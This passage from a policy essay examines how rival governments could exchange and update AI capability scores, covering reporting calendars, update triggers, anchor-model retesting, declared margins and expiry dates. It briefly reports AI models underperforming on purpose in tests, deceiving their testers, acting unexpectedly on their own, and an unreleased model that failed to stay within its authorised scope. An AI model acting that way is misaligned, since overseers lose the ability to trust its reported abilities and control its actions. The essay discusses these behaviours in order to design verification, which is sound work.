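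They could also choose the test date at random after each quarter had ended, and require the state to test the best model it had held on that date. A developer then couldn't plan around the date. The IAEA's short-notice random inspections are a precedent. But the date would fall, on average, six weeks before the end of the quarter, making scores that much older. If the horizon doubles every four months, the declared horizon would be too low by a further factor of 1.3. The state would also have to keep copies of its models from throughout the quarter.

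Both rules depend on the state being honest about which models it has. A state could conceal a model under any calendar, so the rules can at most remove the advantage a state can gain through timing without making a false statement.

### Snapshots and the cost of taking them

With scores reported on a fixed calendar, the official can estimate how fast a rival's AI is improving, which she can't do from a single score. Suppose the rival declares 47 in January, 55 in April and 61 in July. With the same curve as before, and β equal to 1, the odds of success have risen from 0.89 to 1.56 in six months, which implies that the rival's horizon doubles about every seven months. She can now use this rate, instead of the four-month rate, to bring the July score up to date.

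Three scores give only a rough estimate of how fast scores are rising. Chance can move a score on 100 tasks by about five points either way, which is nearly as much as the rises between these reports. The official would also need to know that the rival had used the same scaffold and budget each time. Adding tasks to the test would reduce the error sooner than waiting for more reports.

If one test costs about $25,000, roughly what ARC Prize spent on one of its runs of Astra, a round of ten tests would cost $250,000 per model, or $1 million a year on a quarterly calendar. That is small next to the cost of training such a model. People who can elicit a model's best performance are probably scarcer than money. If they have to repeat all the tests every quarter, they may do so less thoroughly, and a score reported on time from a careless test could mislead the official more than a careful one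 from six months earlier.

Existing schemes reduce the work by limiting what gets reported or checked. The EU code applies its six-monthly rule only to a developer's most capable models and exempts those that haven't changed, and the IAEA spends less effort on states it has already cleared. A state could similarly run a short test every quarter and the full set once a year, or earlier if the short test score rose by more than an agreed amount.

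### What a missed date tells the other side

A fixed calendar also lets states see, without inspections, who has reported late or not at all. Rosa Hernández reported that by February 2023, 50 of the 57 states had sent their Vienna Document data for that year and four others had sent theirs late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had not reported for years, and Russia had refused in writing.

The OSCE follows up missed dates with letters. In *Statement by Mr. Vladimir Kravchenko*, Kravchenko (2025), a Russian delegate, said its chair had written to Russia three times in under three weeks in May 2025 about missing data for 2024. Russia replied each time that it couldn't fulfil its commitments in the current circumstances. The chair usually passes such replies on to all the other states. Kravchenko complained that other states were in breach too, and listed 12 that had sent one kind of notice late that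 year, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. He had an interest in making the list long, but if it is even roughly right, lateness is common among states with nothing in particular to hide.

A missed date is stronger evidence of hiding when few states report late. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that her rival is hiding a large jump in capability, and that a state hiding one would miss its date half the time. If other states miss their dates 12% of the time, as seven of the 57 did in the Vienna exchange, a missed date raises her estimate to 32%. If they miss them only 1% of the time, it rises to 85%. A short grace period and a quick reminder would make missed dates more informative by removing most of the innocent cases.

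A state may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to what it would have declared. Russia said its data would reach states that no longer shared theirs, and Kravchenko claimed that Western countries had passed information about Russian sites to a "third party" that used it for attacks. Russia refused to send its data for 2023 almost a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the other states hardly needed a sign that relations had broken down. A state might likewise miss an AI declaration after relations had already broken down, and the official would learn from it that her rival no longer wanted to cooperate, but not how far its models had advanced.

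## Reports triggered by a change in the model

A fixed calendar requires a state to report even when nothing has changed, and it can leave a much stronger model undeclared for months. Two governments could instead agree on update triggers, which are defined events, such as the release of a new model, that oblige a state to make a new declaration before the next calendar date. New START combined scheduled reports with notifications triggered by specific events.

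Unlike reports on a fixed schedule, reports triggered by a rise in capability limit how wrong a declared score can get. Suppose two states agree to report every five-point rise on Epoch AI's index, which is about four months of progress at recent rates. The declared score would then never be more than five points too low, however fast AI improves, except while testers are preparing the next report. This works only if the declaring state notices each rise and discloses it.

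### Events that could start a report

| Trigger | What starts a report | What the trigger can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Training reaches an agreed multiple of the last declared model's effective compute | Gains from tools, prompts and longer working time |
| New or substantially modified model | A developer releases a new model or makes a large change to an old one | Models that nobody releases |
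| Jump on a cheap test | The score on a short automated test rises by an agreed amount | Skills outside the short test |
| Wider access | A developer gives a model to more people, including its own staff | Improvements for existing users |
| New elicitation method | Anyone publishes a better way of using existing models | Methods that a developer keeps secret |
| Incident | A model causes serious harm, or nearly does | Dangerous skills that nobody has used yet |

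Developers already use several of these together. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on how its member companies test for dangerous capabilities, describes a sequence that starts with the check needing the fewest resources. Some developers skip the full tests for models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the model is specialised, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences. They can run quick tests on larger models throughout training, and test more fully after an unusual jump in the results. One such quick test measures perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A fall in perplexity on scientific papers can show that a model is improving before ordinary benchmarks can.

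Automated comparisons take days, according to the Forum, while thorough tests of a model near a dangerous level take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results raise new questions. A state could therefore run automated comparisons on every version its developers save, and thorough tests only on versions whose scores rise by more than the agreed amount.

A quick test can overstate or understate a model's ability. The Forum says nobody can yet reliably predict how benchmark gains will translate into real-world ability. A model may also gain a new kind of skill, such as operating a computer, while scoring lower on the usual benchmarks. The Forum also says an unexpectedly low score may justify more testing, since the testers may have set up the test badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Between rival states, a rule requiring more testing after such a score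 would make it harder to avoid a report by running the quick test carelessly.

The access trigger exists because some dangers arise before public release, and a trigger tied to release would miss them. The Forum lists models that act on their own in unexpected ways, models that deceive their testers, and the risk that a skilled attacker steals a model's weights during training.

### Effective compute

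Training compute alone makes a poor trigger, because a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation. Effective compute also counts gains from better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the performance improvement the developer would have got by training the earlier model with K times the computation. A developer that doubles its computation and also finds a method that makes each unit twice as productive has raised effective compute fourfold. The idea is close to the compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues, but Anthropic applied it mainly to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

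A trigger based on changes in the model adjusts to the speed of progress. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative rate in which computation and algorithms each improve threefold, so effective compute rises ninefold. If that takes a year, a trigger set at a fourfold rise would require a report every 12 × log 4 / log 9 ≈ 7.6 months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would rise 81-fold a year and a report would be due every 3.8 months, without the two governments having to renegotiate.

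Reasoning models have made effective compute a weaker measure of improvement. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by training models, after pretraining, to work through a problem at length before answering. These models also use more computation on each answer. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mix of data such as code and science, so its measure would have missed both sources of improvement. AISI raised the scores of unchanged models by giving them larger token budgets, a gain no measure of training would record.

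A developer could try to fix the measure by estimating how much extra pretraining would have produced the finished model's scores. But the estimate would depend heavily on the test, as the compute-equivalent gain does, so the choice of tests could decide whether the trigger was met. Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept that it might replace.

### How company rules moved from numbers to judgment

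Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, based the timing of tests on both compute and elapsed time. According to *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic tested models that had reached four times the compute of the last model tested, even in the middle of training, and retested its most capable model every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning.

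In October 2024 Anthropic added a screening step. A model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, as measured by automated tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to measure the effect of those methods. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment when neither condition applied. The company aimed to finish the assessment and decide on the model's safeguards within about a month.

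Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six after experience with the shorter one. Anthropic (2026), a history of the policy, says the last round of tests under the first policy finished three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. The company concluded that the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. This is one company's account of its own rules, and a longer interval also suited it. It still suggests that a government should not assume a rival can double the number of tests without lowering their quality.

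In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The 2025 versions replaced these intervals with an intention to test the company's most powerful models regularly.

Anthropic's July 2026 version also no longer contains a compute multiple. Besides its regular risk reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For models used only internally, it promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research.

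The newer rule is an important improvement because it covers internal models, and the company can also apply it to kinds of progress that a compute multiple would miss. But outsiders can no longer work out when a report is due, because the rule is now vague in the way that Stelling and colleagues criticised in most company frameworks. Rival governments have less reason to trust each other than a company and its customers do, so they would probably need a numerical threshold again. A score on an agreed test would serve better than a compute multiple.

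### Triggers in law

Lawmakers mostly use compute to decide which models a rule covers. CSET notes that the EU's AI Act currently presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Microsoft's framework also uses a training-compute threshold to select models for testing. A fixed threshold cannot trigger updates, because once a developer crosses it, all its later models are above it.

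The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which schedules reports every six months, also contains the most detailed set of triggers. A developer must choose and justify the points at which it will run quick tests. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number or kind of users, the computing power the model uses when answering, or the tools the model can access. Poor results can lead to a full assessment.

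A developer must also update its report on a model whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for the model's safety. The code's examples cover most of the triggers in the table:

- Further training, new tools or more computing power has materially changed what the model can do.
- People have begun to use the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
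- Researchers have found much better ways of testing models, or reasons to doubt the old tests.

If the developer deliberately changes the model and puts the new version on the market, it must update its report first. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, a deadline that a rival government would find hard to enforce. Each report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the safety case would fail, so the developer sets some of its own triggers before it knows whether they will occur. CSET sees a similar advantage in the code's risk levels, which developers must set in advance and so can't adjust when a release is near.

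Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. A developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten days. It must then report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The first deadline can be so short because the initial report need not explain the cause. Washington and Beijing could use their new incident channel for similar notices, but a notice would not replace a fresh score.

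California's SB 53 has a simpler trigger. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not specify how large a modification must be. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same test. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's AI Act, and the laws reflect this by leaving much to the developer's judgment. Two governments that copied the phrase would have to add a numerical threshold, or they could spend months arguing about whether a new checkpoint counted.

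### A five-point trigger on OpenAI's releases

OpenAI's 2026 releases show how a numerical trigger would work. Suppose the United States had declared the Epoch AI index score for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model released in February, and had agreed to report again after a rise of five points. The table covers the later OpenAI models that set records on the index.

| Model | Index score | Rise since OpenAI's previous record | Rise since the last declaration | Report due? |
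|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | – | – | Starting point |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | No |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 3.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 5.7 | 5.7 | Yes |

The trigger would have produced two reports in about seven months, roughly as many as quarterly reporting, but they would have followed the two largest changes rather than fixed dates unrelated to releases. Requiring a report for every new record would have added a third, for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored only two points higher.

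The result for Astra depends on which edition of the index the governments use. A later edition of Epoch AI's table puts GPT-5.5 Pro, the April model, at 162 instead of 161.3, which makes Astra exactly five points higher. A report would then be due if the agreement's threshold were "five points or more", but not if it were "more than five". Neither model changed between the two editions; Epoch AI had only re-estimated the scores.

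Ordinary measurement error causes the same problem. If each score is uncertain by about plus or minus 3 points, as Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 suggests, and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about plus or minus 4.2 points. A true rise of three points would then set off the trigger about one time in five, and a true rise of eight points would fail to set it off about one time in eight.

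The two governments could require testers to score both models on the same edition, which would remove the re-estimation problem but leave the measurement error. They could also treat any borderline result as a rise, because an unnecessary report requires only a round of testing, while a missing one may leave a government planning around the wrong model for months.

### When the clock starts

Epoch AI's scores for these models became available only after OpenAI released them, so the example counts time from release. That choice matters for a model like Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "critical" capability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It began rolling Astra out 27 days later, on 3 September.

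If delivery took a week, a report triggered by that first warning could have reached the other government by 14 August, 20 days before the rollout. A report triggered by the release would have arrived on 10 September, when customers already had the model. If delivery had taken 50 days, as it did for the official's January score, the reports would have arrived on 26 September and 23 October, both after the rollout.

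Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, which suggests that its staff were already using the model. A reporting rule based on internal use would therefore have applied before 7 August, though the exact date is not public.

An early trigger may make a report due before there is a score to declare. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI had said only that it could not exclude a dangerous level of skill. States could ask for two reports, a short notice that testing is under way and then a score when the tests are finished. The EU code has a similar arrangement for incidents.

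A rule that requires a report only when a model is released would not have required one for GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. The unreleased model still counted towards the frontier score. If it was more capable than Astra, the declared score under this rule would have been too low for as long as the model was unreleased. Only a trigger based on internal use, compute or an internal test could have prompted a report.

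Anthropic's 30-day period starts when the company determines that an internal model is riskier, so a company that was slow to decide would also start the period late. Two governments would do better to start it at an event that leaves a dated record, such as the end of the main training run, the first score above the threshold, or the day when more than an agreed number of staff first had access.

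### What the rival can see

Three objections apply to triggers in general: the other government can't see when a trigger has been met, a developer can stay below a trigger by splitting a large change into smaller ones, and the developer's own government may not know what has changed. These objections affect the six triggers differently.

| Trigger | Can the rival see it fire? | Can a developer avoid it in small steps? | Would the developer's government know? |
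|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Rarely | Yes, if the baseline moves with each model | Only if the developer reports it |
| New or modified model | Releases yes, modifications seldom | Yes, with a series of small modifications | Releases yes, modifications seldom |
| Jump on a cheap test | Only if it can use the model | Yes, if the baseline moves with each model | Only if the developer reports it |
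| Wider access | Public access only | Yes, by adding users gradually | Public access only |
| New elicitation method | Yes, if someone publishes it | Hardly, because outsiders publish many of the methods | Yes, if someone publishes it |
| Incident | Sometimes, through the victims | No | If the victims or the developer report it |

The earliest triggers are the hardest to observe from abroad. A government can watch for releases and published papers without an agreement, but it needs an agreement mainly to learn about compute, internal tests and internal use. If a scheme relies on triggers alone, a quarter without a report could mean either that nothing changed or that a change went unreported. Suppose five-point rises come about three times a year, so that the chance of at least one in any quarter is roughly even. If the official thinks her rival would report four rises out of five, there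 is still a 17% chance that one occurred in a quarter without a report. If she thinks it would report only half of them, the chance is 33%.

The Vienna Document requires a state with nothing to report to say so. The same rule would help here too, with a quarterly statement that no trigger has occurred. A state hiding a rise would then have to make a false statement rather than stay silent. The other government could check some of these statements later by testing the model once its developer sells it. If the model scored far above its last declared score a few days after a statement that nothing had changed, the declaring state would need to explain the difference.

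### Splitting a change into small steps

If an agreement required a report whenever effective compute rose fourfold over the previous model, a developer could train three successive models, each with a threefold rise, and reach 27 times the original level without having to report. In the OpenAI example, if each model had been compared with the previous record, GPT-5.5 Pro would not have triggered a report, and the declared score would have been 5.4 points too low until Astra.

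The remedy is to measure every change against the last declared model. The second of the three training steps would then bring the total to nine times the declared level and trigger a report. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly compared each model with the last one that had undergone a full assessment. Its 2026 policy compares a model with all those whose risks the company has analysed in public, including in the documents it publishes at release. That baseline can rise with every small release, which does little harm when each analysis is public. It would do more harm between states if a developer's domestic report could reset the baseline without the rival state receiving a score.

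Developers could also avoid triggering a report by improving some skills and not others. If a model improved sharply at breaking into networks and got slightly worse at everything else, a composite index might rise by less than five points. Separate triggers for each dangerous skill would catch such gains, but they would require more tests and produce more false alarms. Gains from elicitation are the hardest to add up, since engineers may make dozens of small improvements to a scaffold and never test them together. In 2024, Anthropic dealt with this by assuming that six months of such improvements were enough to justify a new assessment, which in effect made the trigger the passage of time.

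### What a government knows about its own developers

A state can't declare a change it hasn't heard about. A private developer might train a model further, find a better scaffold and give the result to its own engineers without any official learning of it. The other government might then wrongly suspect deceit.

Domestic reporting duties are the obvious answer, and the laws already described provide some of them. Besides its duties on new models and internal use, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But these reports go to a state agency and a European regulator. To make declarations to China, the United States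 would need a federal reporting duty with the same triggers as the agreement, so that the same events require a report under both.

Enforcing such a duty depends partly on what the companies record. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. They also found that seven of the 12 companies they graded scored zero on involving internal auditors. Using an agreed score as the trigger would make it clear when a developer had to report, but someone would still have to check the developer's records. The agreement could require each state to pass and enforce a reporting law, and treat an unreported change as a breach only if the government had known about it or had failed to enforce the law. That would protect honest governments when companies hide changes, but a dishonest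 government could falsely claim it hadn't known.

A report triggered by a change in the model can reach a rival state later than a scheduled one if the developer and its government are slow to pass it on. If a developer takes 30 days to write up a change, as Anthropic allows itself for internal models, and another week to tell its government, which then takes 50 days to deliver the declaration, the rival learns of the change after 87 days. With quarterly tests and delivery within a week, a change would wait six and a half weeks on average for the next test, and the rival would learn of it after about 53 days.

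## Retesting, margins and expiry dates

Whatever reporting schedule two governments choose, officials will often have to use scores that are weeks or months old. An agreement could help them by requiring the rival government to retest its declared models, state how far it expects their scores to rise before the next report, and give a date after which officials should stop relying on that estimate.

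### A rule for retesting

Re-evaluation means testing an already declared model again with current methods. A workable rule could have five steps:

1. When a state declares a score, it stores the weights, the scaffold, the model's answers and the test settings, and puts the hash of the weights in the declaration.
2. In the next round, its testers run the same weights on the current test twice, once with the old scaffold and budget and once with the best elicitation they now know.
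3. In the same round, they run at least one anchor model, which has frozen weights, a frozen scaffold and a frozen budget.
4. The state sends the revised score beside the old one, with both test dates, and explains the difference.
5. Both governments keep the old score on file, marked as superseded.

The revisions would also supply the missing evidence on how much a carefully measured score usually rises in a year. After two years of quarterly rounds, the official would have about seven revisions from her rival and could use them to judge how large a rise to allow for in its next score.

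Retesting takes staff, and METR says it measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited. To save staff time, a state could retest only its latest declared model. When a stronger model replaces that one, testers would run both in the same round, which would also make the comparison more precise. METR puts the error in a single time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, but the error in comparing two models is a bit smaller because their results are correlated.

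### What an anchor model shows

Suppose the rival's testers hold their next round in July. Since January, the test's developers have replaced some of the 100 tasks and moved to new software. The scores below are invented.

| Run | January test | July test | July result on January's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor model, frozen scaffold | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Declared model, January scaffold | 47 | 52 | 47 |
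| Declared model, July scaffold | – | 60 | 55 |
| Newest model, July scaffold | – | 74 | 70 |

Nobody changed the anchor model, so its five extra points must come from the test becoming easier. Without the anchor, the official would see the declared model go from 47 to 60 and credit the rival's engineers with all 13 points, when only about 8 came from their work. The newest model scores another 15 points higher on January's scale.

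The last column adjusts the July scores using the odds of success. The anchor's odds rose from 40:60 to 45:55, a factor of 1.23, so dividing the odds behind the other July scores by 1.23 puts them on January's scale. This method relies on the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, the statistical theory of tests. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds that an AI model solves a task equals the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. If every task becomes easier by the same amount, every model's odds therefore rise by the same factor. A model that scored 90 in January would gain less than two points from a change that gave the anchor five, so subtracting five from its July score would hide real progress. The conversion is approximate because a real test mixes easy and hard tasks.

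In this example, the declared model with its January scaffold gives the same information as the anchor. But only the rival has that model's weights, so the official has to trust the rival's result. If the anchor is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, both governments can run it. A large disagreement between their results would mean they were not running the same test.

A single run on 100 tasks can be off by about five points by chance, which is as large as the shift in the example. Averaging ten runs would cut that error to about 1.6 points. An anchor is usually an older, cheaper model, so ten runs should be affordable.

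### Choosing the anchors

METR's January 2026 revision shows how much error a poorly chosen anchor can cause. If METR had used only the version of GPT-4 whose horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 as its anchor, it would have concluded that the new test cut horizons by more than half, and it would have expected GPT-5 to fall from 138 minutes to about 58. GPT-5 actually scored 214, so it would have seemed to improve 3.7-fold although the model had not changed. METR also retested o3, an OpenAI model much closer to GPT-5 in ability, and its horizon rose from 94 minutes to 121. With o3 as the anchor, METR would have expected GPT-5 to score 178 minutes, and the spurious gain would have been only about 20%.

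METR's statistical correction in March supports the same conclusion. It changed earlier models' horizons less than recent ones', so an old anchor would have missed much of the change. Anchors therefore need to be close in ability to the models a state declares. Since those models keep improving, testers would have to add a new anchor periodically and run it beside the old one for at least one round.

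They should also take anchors from more than one developer. METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new software. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old software, while the three Anthropic models showed no significant difference. With only Anthropic anchors, METR would probably have concluded that the software made no difference.

Test authors can use unchanged tasks as anchors too. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), the researchers gave candidate tasks to a panel of reference models. They kept a task if at least one model sometimes solved it and sometimes failed, since a task that every model always solves or always fails does not help distinguish the models. The remaining tasks define a scale on which the researchers can place new ones. If a model is much stronger than the panel, few of these tasks match its level,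 so the researchers generate harder ones.

Linking two rounds adds its own error. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) recommends giving more weight to anchor tasks with more responses, and dropping any whose estimated difficulty has not settled in either round. It also carries the link's uncertainty into the final scores. In the invented example, with ten runs of the anchor in each round, the five-point shift would be uncertain by about two points, so a revised score of 55 would be less precise than a fresh score of 55 on an unchanged test.

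Models make better anchors than people. Few people can sit every version of a long exam, and those who try get tired or improve with practice. A frozen model can answer every question in every version, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, and it does not get tired or learn. The engineers who build its scaffold do learn, which is one reason to freeze the scaffold as well as the weights.

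### When the grader changes

A test's results also depend on who grades the answers. In Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI agent that interviews job applicants, reviewer A scored every recording alone until 21 May 2026. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

The agent's raw average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for how strict each reviewer was, the gain was 0.102 a month, and their smoothed estimate of the agent's quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. A stricter reviewer had arrived while the agent was improving, which hid almost all of the improvement in the raw averages.

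Zhang and Esposito could separate the agent's quality from the reviewers' severity because both reviewers scored recordings from some of the same batches. They treat each score as the sum of the agent's quality in that batch, the reviewer's severity and random noise. The agent was the same for both reviewers within a batch, so the gap between their averages measures the difference in severity. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, and B's greater severity lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. The agent had improved by 0.48 since 9 May, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13.

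Reviewer A scored every batch, so her scores served as an anchor. Her scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, close to the adjusted figure. This check would fail if both reviewers had slowly become more lenient, since the data would look the same as if the agent had improved. States could catch that drift by having graders rescore some of the anchor model's old answers, which don't change.

B's strictness relative to A varied by measure, so a single correction would not have been enough. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and B flagged critical failures in 2.0% of recordings, against A's 5.0%. Two governments that test several skills would need to compare graders, and probably anchor models too, separately for each skill.

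Many AI tests use another model to grade open-ended answers, and developers update those models too. Zhang and Esposito advise treating each version of the grader as a new reviewer. When a state changed its grader, it would have the old and new versions score the same subset of answers before comparing any totals.

### Declaring a margin

Retesting corrects a score only when the next report arrives. To cover the time until then, a state can declare a margin on top of its measured score, equal to the gain it expects before the next report. In January, the rival would declare that its best model had solved 47 tasks, and give a higher number that it did not expect any of its models to exceed before the next report.

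The idea comes from the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended to developers. They argued that developers should treat a measured capability as a lower bound and act early, for example by restricting access to a model before it reaches the level they consider dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and met a threshold once it had passed half the tasks. The model in the first example, which averaged 28 of 100 tasks with one try each, solves 40 of them one time in five and another 20 every time. Under Anthropic's rule it would pass 60 tasks, which is over the threshold.

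Anthropic's buffer lowers the capability level that triggers the alarm, while a declared margin raises the reported score. The arithmetic is the same, but two governments would need a declared margin because they have no agreed danger level to lower.

Suppose the rival declares a time horizon of five hours, tests every quarter and delivers each result within a week. The score will then be up to 98 days old when the next one replaces it. If horizons double about every four months, or 122 days, the declared upper figure is

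5 × 2^(98/122) ≈ 8.7 hours

On the 100-task test, with the same curve as before and β equal to 1, that growth raises a score of 47 to about 61, a margin of 14 points. If the rival tested only once a year, it would have to declare an upper figure of about 41 hours.

This estimate depends on the growth rate. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the upper figure would be 8.4 or 10.7 hours, respectively. Measurement error matters more. If a measured five hours could really be ten, a margin covering both error and growth has to reach about 17 hours.

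The official could work out these figures from public trends without the rival's help. But the rival knows things she doesn't, such as whether a large training run will finish in February. If it expects the new model to solve 75 tasks, it has to declare 75, even if the public trend points to 61. She could infer from the higher figure that something was coming, but not what it was. A rival that wanted to keep the training run secret, though, would be tempted to declare 61 anyway.

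Davidson and colleagues add that the size of a buffer should depend on how fast new methods improve existing models, and that developers can use a smaller one if they monitor how people use their models. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how to combine forecasting with monitoring. A company can hire testers who are more skilled than a lone attacker, but it cannot match the whole research community, which keeps finding better ways to use the same model. It can forecast those gains and also rerun its tests each time conditions change. In an agreement between states, the margin would reflect the forecast, and retesting would serve as the monitoring.

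Redwood Research's condition for this approach is that the software stays secure on the developer's servers. The developer can then respond if a retest finds that the model has become dangerous. If someone has stolen the weights, the developer can measure the danger but not remove it. A foreign government is always in that position because it can't withdraw a rival's model, so it depends more on the forecast than the developer does.

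### When a score expires

The rival tested its model on 10 January and the margin was calculated for 98 days, so the declaration would expire on 18 April. Until then, the official could reasonably assume that the rival's best model would solve between 47 and 61 tasks. After that date, the agreement would require her to treat the 47 as a lower bound only.

The lower bound lasts because a state that has shown a capability keeps it as long as it keeps the weights and the scaffold. The bound would be wrong only if the original result was unsound, for instance because the answers had leaked into the training data. The official received the declaration on 1 March and could rely on its upper bound for 48 days. By 1 June, when she briefs the minister, the upper bound has been out of date for 44 days. She should tell him that the rival can solve at least 47 tasks, and that its declaration no longer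 gives any reason to think it can't solve many more.

An expiry date also means that a state's last score lapses automatically if the state stops reporting. Without an expiry date, a score tends to stay in briefing papers until a new one replaces it, so a rival that stops reporting while its models improve still benefits from its last reassuring score.

Regulators of nuclear power, railways and petrochemical plants already require safety cases, which set out, with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use under particular conditions. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch one for an AI model. It lists the assumptions under which the argument holds, and includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from scaffolds and prompts, and for further training that uses over 10% of the computation spent on pretraining. Once gains had used up the buffer, the developer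 would have to prepare a new safety case. They offer the sketch only as an illustration, and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) limits each safety case to a deployment window, the period for which the developer has argued that the system is safe. Extending the window requires a new assessment, as renewing a nuclear plant's licence does. The paper also calls for auditors to check continuously whether the argument still holds, and for regulators to revoke the certificate immediately if it doesn't. The argument could stop holding if, for example, a user found a new way round the model's restrictions or the model learned something dangerous while in use.

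A declared score could list its assumptions in the same way:

- The rival has not changed the declared weights.
- Nobody has found a scaffold that raises the score by more than the margin.
- No stronger model is in use inside the state.
- The tasks have not leaked.

If one of these assumptions failed before 18 April, the upper figure would lapse at once, but the lower bound would usually remain, except perhaps after a leak. No authority stands above two rival states to revoke a figure as a regulator can revoke a certificate, and the rival may know that an assumption has failed and keep quiet. The expiry date is the backstop because it takes effect even if the rival says nothing.

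How long a score stays valid should depend on what it describes. Zhang and Esposito expect fewer unexplained score changes in an agent whose developer records every change and uses dated versions of the underlying model than in one that runs on whatever version the supplier currently offers. A score for a fixed model with a confirmed hash could therefore stay valid longer than one for a service that its developer keeps updating. A frontier score should probably expire soonest, because a single new model can overtake it.

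### What a test cannot rule out

One objection to declaring an upper figure is that, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, no evaluation can establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities.

Clymer and colleagues accept the difficulty but think testers can reduce it by fine-tuning the model on examples of people doing the task. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least in the way the people did. Redwood Research explains that such evidence is incomplete because AI agents often work in ways people don't. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts, so training a model to copy people could make it perform worse.

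Testers can also measure how far a model is from succeeding at a dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving it easier versions of the task. A model that fails all but the simplest version is further from being dangerous than one that fails only the hardest, although both would score zero on the full task. The official could learn more from the 53 unsolved tasks if the rival also reported how many of their easier versions its model had solved.

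None of this helps if a rival state wants to declare a low score, because it can choose weak testers or tell them to stop early. So the official should read the upper figure as a forecast by an interested party, not as a limit. The figure is still useful because it commits the rival to a number that later events may contradict.

### How wide a margin can be and still inform

Another objection is that an official learns very little from a margin wide enough to be safe. A declared horizon of five hours with an upper figure of 17 hours covers everything from a modest model to a very strong one.

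This matters more the closer a rival is to a capability level that would worry the other government. Suppose both governments are concerned about horizons of 100 hours. Allowing for growth and measurement error multiplies the measured horizon by about 3.5, so a rival that measures below about 29 hours can still declare an upper figure under 100. Above 29 hours, its declaration no longer rules out a 100-hour horizon.

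The governments could raise that limit to about 40 hours either by having the rival test monthly instead of quarterly or by cutting the measurement error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.4. Cutting the error would take roughly four times as many tasks. METR's experience suggests that adding long tasks helps most with the strongest models. When METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

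Even these improvements may not be enough for a state whose best model is close to the dangerous level. The governments would then have to choose between very frequent reports and a declaration that gives only a lower bound.

### Scoring the forecast afterwards

The official can check a forecast only when the next report arrives. Over several reports, she can learn whether to trust the rival's margins.

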